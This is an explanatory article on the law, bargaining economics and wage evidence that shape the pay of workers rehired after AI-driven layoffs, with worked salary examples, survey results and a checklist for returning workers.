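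The federal rule can also help people who still have a job. If an employer changes the terms of the work without a contractual right to do so, the Department of Labor treats the change as the end of the old contract and an offer of a new one. An American in Zhou's position might therefore be able to reject the 40% cut, leave and claim benefits if the new pay was substantially below the local norm.

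### One worker, offered 20% less

Suppose an insurer pays a 52-year-old claims handler 50,000 a year in local currency. In April 2027 it dismisses her, saying that AI will do her work. Four months later it offers her the same job at 40,000. The insurer could probably make this offer in all these places, because her old contract has ended and she is free to refuse. Where she lives would determine what she could claim for the dismissal and what she might lose by refusing the offer.

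In Britain, her best claim would be that the insurer dismissed her to fill the job more cheaply. An email from April proposing to readvertise the job at 40,000 would be strong evidence, and the new law would then make the dismissal automatically unfair unless the insurer was in severe financial trouble. If the insurer had honestly expected AI to replace her, she would probably have to rely on an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. She might also have missed the deadline, which has usually been three months from dismissal. The 2025 Act extends it to six months, but in its April timetable the government said only that the change would come no earlier than October 2026.

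If she worked in an EU country, the works council directive would not help her with the lower salary. If the insurer had cut jobs in several member states, its works council should have had the chance to give an opinion first, though most of the revised rules do not apply yet. National law and any collective agreement would determine whether she could challenge her dismissal or insist on her old pay.

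In the United States, the offer would probably be lawful unless a union contract set a higher wage or the insurer was treating her worse because of her age. Her benefits would depend on local pay. If similar jobs in the area paid $46,000 to $56,000, the offer would be

(46,000 − 40,000) ÷ 46,000 ≈ 13%

below the bottom of the range, and she could probably refuse it and keep them. If similar jobs paid $38,000 to $48,000, a refusal would be much riskier.

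Her case would probably be strongest in China, if the courts followed the Hangzhou ruling. The dismissal would be unlawful, whatever the insurer offered her later, and she would normally have a year to start arbitration. Chinese law also lets an unlawfully dismissed worker ask to continue the old contract, which in her case paid 50,000, if it can still be performed. The insurer would find it hard to argue that it can't be, because it had offered her the same job.

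## What decides whether a returning worker earns less or more

In many places, an insurer can legally offer a dismissed claims handler her old job at 20% less pay. Whether she accepts depends largely on her other options. If she has a good offer from another insurer, she can hold out for her old salary or more, but if her savings are running out, she may have to take the cut. The insurer, in turn, has little reason to pay her more than it would cost to get the work done another way.

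### The range that suits both sides

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they would accept a job. It depends on their other job offers, how likely they are to get a better one, and how long they can live on savings and unemployment benefits. Two people who did the same job on the same salary can have very different reservation wages if one has a year's savings and the other needs money for this week's rent.

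An employer would pay a returning worker no more than its best alternative would cost. It could instead hire someone new, whom it would have to recruit and train, hire someone in a country with lower wages, or buy better software.

Suppose a worker earned $80,000 before the layoff and now has an offer of $68,000 from another company. She likes both jobs equally, so she would return for anything above $68,000. A new hire would also cost $80,000 a year, plus $12,000 for recruitment and training. If the employer looks only at the first year, it would pay her up to

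$80,000 + $12,000 = $92,000.

Any salary from $68,000 to $92,000 suits both of them. She could therefore return on 15% less than before or 15% more, and if they met halfway she would get exactly her old salary. Small changes to the example move the result:

| Change to the example | Least the worker would accept | Most the employer would pay | Halfway | Compared with $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
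| None | $68,000 | $92,000 | $80,000 | The same |
| Another company offers her $78,000 | $78,000 | $92,000 | $85,000 | +6% |
| Recruiting and training a stranger costs $30,000 | $68,000 | $110,000 | $89,000 | +11% |
| An offshore worker could do the job for $45,000 | $68,000 | $45,000 | No rehire | None |

In the offshore case, the employer fills the job again with an offshore worker at a much lower wage, and the former employee takes the other company's offer. If the employer needed two offshore workers to match her output, they would cost $90,000 together, and rehiring her would be possible again.

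Forrester expects more cases like the offshore one, while Gartner expects more in which recruitment is expensive. A junior employee may also be the cheaper alternative to a returning worker.

It is only a convenient assumption that pay settles halfway between the least the worker would accept and the most the employer would offer. The employer knows what she used to earn, but she probably doesn't know how many applicants it has turned down or how much trouble the vacancy is causing. If she reveals that she has no other offers, she may end up near the bottom of that range.

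The employer also pays the $12,000 only once. If it expects either worker to stay for three years, hiring a stranger costs $84,000 a year on average, so it would pay the former employee no more than that. It could pay a higher salary if it needs the former employee only for a short time, for instance while it waits for better software.

### How low workers say they would go

The best evidence on what laid-off workers would accept comes from a survey in Illinois in autumn 2018. For *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* (2023), Davis and Krolikowski asked people who had just started to receive unemployment benefits whether they would have taken a pay cut to keep their old job for another 12 months. They randomly varied the size of the cut across respondents. About 400 people on permanent layoff answered for each size, according to the economists' summary in Microeconomic Insights. The table also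 shows what each cut would mean for someone earning $80,000.

| Pay cut | New salary | Share who would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $76,000 | 60.6% |
| 10% | $72,000 | 52.3% |
| 15% | $68,000 | 43.7% |
| 20% | $64,000 | 38.4% |
| 25% | $60,000 | 32.4% |

Many people would accept less pay, and some would accept much less. Workers who had earned more than similar people were especially willing, presumably because they expected other employers to offer them less. Among those who refused, half said they had better options elsewhere and 38% found the proposal insulting. Someone who feels insulted might turn down $76,000 from their old employer and accept $72,000 from a new one.

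The survey asked about keeping a job, so its results may not apply to returning to one. Someone out of work for five months may be more desperate than the people surveyed, who had only just begun to claim benefits, while someone who has found a new job has less reason to go back. The survey also missed people who found work before claiming benefits, and its answers were hypothetical. Unemployment was low in 2018, and Davis and Krolikowski expect more people to accept pay cuts in a weaker economy.

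Fewer than 3% of the laid-off workers had discussed a cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employers as an alternative to the layoff. Davis and Krolikowski estimate that in 23% of permanent layoffs, the worker would have accepted a 5% pay cut and the cut would have saved the job. That estimate relies on workers' guesses about what their employers would have done. Nearly 40% did not know why their employer had not proposed a cut, and the economists assumed that their cases resembled the rest.

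Employers are reluctant to cut the pay of existing staff partly because doing so can damage morale or drive the best people away. They may feel freer to make a low offer after a layoff, when the old contract has ended and nobody's current salary has to fall. The Illinois survey did not test this, but it would help explain why a company that never proposed a pay cut before dismissing someone might offer that person less to return.

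An employer may not save much by waiting for a former employee to become desperate. For *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, Krueger and Mueller interviewed unemployed people in New Jersey every week for up to 24 weeks. The lowest wage they said they would accept fell by only 0.05% to 0.14% a week. Over 26 weeks, about as long as the workers in Visier's data were away, that is a drop of 1.3% to 3.6%, so someone who would have accepted $72,000 at first would still want at least $69,400.

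The decline came mainly from older people and those who had savings at the start. People without savings may have expected less from the beginning. Brookings, an American think tank, cites research in which people with more savings took longer to find work but found jobs that suited them better. It also cites a finding that workers aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find new ones than those aged 35 to 44. An older worker may be in a weak position to ask a former employer for more money, even if they know its business very well.

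US government training programmes raised displaced workers' earnings, according to a study reported by the Harvard Gazette (2025). The study also compared occupations by their exposure to AI.

### What other employers pay after a layoff

Workers who lose a job seem less likely to match their old pay elsewhere than they were two years ago. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the employer. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old earnings, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey, in January 2024.

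A worker who returns to the old employer for 5% less pay may therefore be doing no worse than many people who went elsewhere. But the figures cover jobs lost for any reason, including plant closures, and do not show how much AI contributed to the decline. Many people in the earlier survey had also looked for work in the unusually strong job market of 2021 and 2022.

In the past, people whose occupations lost work to new technology have done worse than other job losers. Fortune (2026) reports on a study by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, who used four decades of data on individual workers to follow people who lost jobs in occupations that technology had overtaken since 1980. According to KTVZ, an Oregon television station, these people took about a month longer to find work than other job losers, and their real earnings fell by more than 3%, while other job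 losers' earnings barely fell. Over ten years their earnings growth fell short by nearly 10 percentage points. AI could have a different effect because it can do a much wider range of work than most earlier technologies.

The reasons pay falls after a layoff matter when a worker is rehired. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied people who lost jobs in the Great Recession and found that their earnings losses came mostly from lower hourly wages, not shorter hours. In a March 2026 revision, Lachowska and colleagues attribute only 17% of the losses to workers having left employers that paid everyone well. In their earlier version, they pointed mainly to the loss of specific skills, or of a job that suited the worker particularly well.

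If that is right, a former employee can be worth more to the old employer than to anyone else. A claims handler may know the exceptions in 12 of her insurer's products, which a rival with different products has no reason to pay for. Her offers from other employers will be low, but replacing her will be expensive. This makes a deal more likely, but it doesn't determine whether she or the insurer gets most of the benefit.

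In some industries, workers can more easily take their knowledge to another employer. *Post-Layoff Earnings among Semiconductor Workers* compared workers in Silicon Valley between 1984 and 1987. Laid-off workers who found new jobs in high technology earned about as much as those rehired by their old employers. An engineer whose skills are useful across the industry can therefore refuse a low offer more easily, provided the industry is hiring.

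Other economists have studied recall, in which an employer takes back someone it laid off. Leenders estimates that up to 12% of people displaced in mass layoffs are recalled. *Recall over the Life Cycle* (2022) found that older workers are more likely to be recalled, and that wages change by significantly different amounts when people return to an old employer, take a new job after unemployment or move directly between jobs. But this research includes temporary layoffs, such as when a factory stops a production line for eight weeks and tells its staff to expect a call. The average raise of 5% that Visier reported is more relevant here, because workers on temporary layoff have not had to bargain over a job that the employer meant to abolish.

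### Pay in work exposed to AI

Economists disagree about whether AI has started to lower wages. Lower wages elsewhere would affect rehiring by leaving a returning worker with worse alternatives, even if nobody had used AI to replace that worker.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wages in the occupations that used AI most had fallen about 6.7% behind others since 2023, with no significant effect on employment. These were occupations in which AI already handled at least half of the tasks, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. About 5.8 million Americans work in them, and the paper estimates their lost income at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. Torsten Slok is chief economist at the investment company Apollo.

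Edlich and Slok describe this as wage growth that was 6.7 percentage points slower, but the figure is the average gap in wages after 2023, not a yearly difference. The gap was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, and not statistically significant for the highest-paid quarter. They also give 5.4% for the second-lowest quarter, but the estimate in their regression is 5.7% and not statistically significant.

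The paper matched only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and its measure of AI use comes from one company. It also compares average wages in each occupation, and those averages would fall if companies hired more beginners. The conclusion that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages is therefore plausible, but the data don't establish it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by Stanford economists, found almost the opposite. It used ADP payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay had changed little.

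Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at new hires and people who stayed with the same employer, because a fall in hiring can hide a fall in pay. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, which fits Slok's finding. Among new hires, young people's starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure, while older people's rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. The result for older hires is mildly encouraging for experienced people returning to work, since a rehired worker would normally appear in data like these as a new hire.

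The two studies measure different things. The Stanford study's definition of exposed work covers far more people than Slok's 5.8 million, and its sample has more large firms than the economy does. Its pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime, shares and tips, so they would miss cuts to any of these. Wages may also be slow to adjust. The Stanford economists do not claim that AI caused the fall in young people's employment, and the gap shrinks by about half when they allow for differences in education between occupations.

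A third study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), looks more directly at workers' bargaining position. It compares occupations near the top and near the bottom of the range of exposure to AI in knowledge-based industries such as finance and information. Advertised wages fell by 8.7% in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, and starting wages fell by 10.8%. Direct moves from one job to another dropped by more than a quarter, but workers were no more likely to be out of work for long.

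Azar and colleagues conclude that exposed workers have fewer attractive jobs to move to, which lets employers pay less without losing them. In the worker's case above, suppose all advertised salaries fell by 8.7%. Her outside offer would drop from $68,000 to about $62,100, but a stranger would also become cheaper, at about $73,000 plus the same $12,000. The halfway salary would be

($62,100 + $85,000) ÷ 2 ≈ $73,600,

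or 8% less than she used to earn. She would take a pay cut even though her skills, and the reasons the employer wants her back, had not changed.

Starting wages fell most in junior positions, by 7.5% by 2026, while the estimate for senior positions was small and not statistically significant. Within junior positions, workers over 40 seem to have lost the most. These results conflict with Stanford's finding that young people's starting pay did not depend on exposure to AI. The study that found the fall used starting wages partly estimated by the data company Revelio, which is a reason for caution, though advertised wages fell too. The evidence is more consistent for senior positions, where neither study found a clear fall in starting pay.

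An earlier study seems to show the opposite, but the workers whose pay rose more in dollars also earned more to begin with. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings (2025)* found that weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations between December 2022 and August 2025, compared with $60 in the less exposed half. If the two groups had started at $1,500 and $900 a week, for example, both raises would have been about 7%.

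Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, cites a literature review that found little evidence in most data of a general fall in jobs or wages. Some workers could still get weaker offers, so a person negotiating a return needs to know about pay in their own occupation.

### What layoffs cost the employer

Orgvue estimates that companies spend $1.27 for every $1 they save through layoffs, according to Axios. The costs include severance and unemployment insurance, which employers often overlook.

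The result depends heavily on the period, which Axios does not give. A company pays severance once but saves the salary every year. If the $1 is the first year's saving and all the costs are one-off, the layoff pays for itself after

1.27 × 12 ≈ 15 months.

A company that refilled the job at the same salary after six months would have recovered only 50 cents of its $1.27. That fits Careerminds' finding that restaffing cost some companies more than the cuts had saved.

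These losses should not affect what the employer offers a former employee. Suppose it paid $20,000 in severance to the worker who earned $80,000. It can't get that money back whether it hires her, a stranger or nobody, so she is still worth up to $92,000 to it in the first year. Managers who promised investors a saving may still try to make up some of the loss by offering her $65,000. She would then take the other company's $68,000 offer, and they would have to spend $92,000 on a stranger.

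Gartner's 2026 survey of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion suggests that many companies gained little from their cuts. Among companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). Those with high returns on the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low returns or worse results.

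The successful companies also made cuts, so the cuts did not necessarily reduce returns. The companies that gained most used AI to make their staff more productive. The same software would also make someone new to the company more productive, so a returning employee can ask for higher pay only if she uses it better than the other people the employer could hire, perhaps because she can tell when its answers are wrong for this company.

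### The economist who came back to Syndio

One of the few public cases of a named person being laid off and rehired comes from Syndio, an American company that sells pay analysis software. Its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, described the case in Fortune in August 2026. Syndio cut jobs in May as it reorganised around AI, and laid off Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. In August he applied for a newly opened role and Syndio rehired him.

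Colacurcio describes how the worker felt on his return and admits that the company's layoff announcement, which he found still in his inbox, was cold. She does not give his old or new salary, or say whether he received severance, whether his five years of service still count, or how the new role compares with the old one. She also does not say that AI had taken over his work.

Colacurcio's account would fit either a pay cut or a raise for Vidales. He had been out of his job for about three months and had shown he was willing to return by applying, which could have let Syndio offer him less. But Syndio had also lost people it wanted to keep. During the layoffs, it gave other employees more responsibility and a quota to meet, with the chance to earn more. Colacurcio assumed they would stay because jobs were hard to find, but several resigned within months. Those vacancies may have made Vidales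 more valuable to the company.

Most public accounts of rehiring don't include pay. An executive can admit that replacing workers was a mistake and describe hiring them back without revealing anyone's salary, and the workers may have good reasons to keep their pay private.

### What to check before going back

A worker who gets a call from a former employer can find out some of what the bargaining depends on. The Associated Press guide by Bussewitz offers advice from management experts, and the research on pay suggests further checks:

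- **Other offers.** Recent advertisements for similar jobs show what a stranger would cost the employer and what the worker might earn elsewhere. An actual offer is better, because advertised jobs can be hard to get.
- **Why the job reopened.** If the software failed at something the worker does well, the employer probably needs that person. If sales have simply recovered, a stranger may do just as well.
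- **The employer's alternatives.** A vacancy that has been open for months suggests that the employer is struggling to find anyone else. Advertisements for the same work in a cheaper country suggest the opposite.
- **The whole package.** A matching salary can hide a smaller bonus, lost years of service or freelance status. The worker should also check whether returning means repaying any severance.
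- **Training and promotion.** Workers can ask what training they would get and how their career at the company might develop now that it uses AI.

Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that a returning worker might propose a bigger job instead of the old one. Someone who used to answer customers' questions for a retailer could check the chatbot's conversations and recommend improvements, and perhaps get a raise for it. Those improvements could eventually make the job unnecessary.

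Holtom therefore suggests asking for a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the employer ends it early. Such a clause can be worth more than a higher salary. Suppose the employer offers $80,000 with no guarantee, and there is a one in four chance that it will cut the job again after six months. Ignoring any new job or benefits, the worker can expect to earn

0.75 × $80,000 + 0.25 × $40,000 = $70,000

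in the first year. A contract at $76,000 that pays out the full year whatever happens would be worth $6,000 more, although on paper it is a 5% pay cut.
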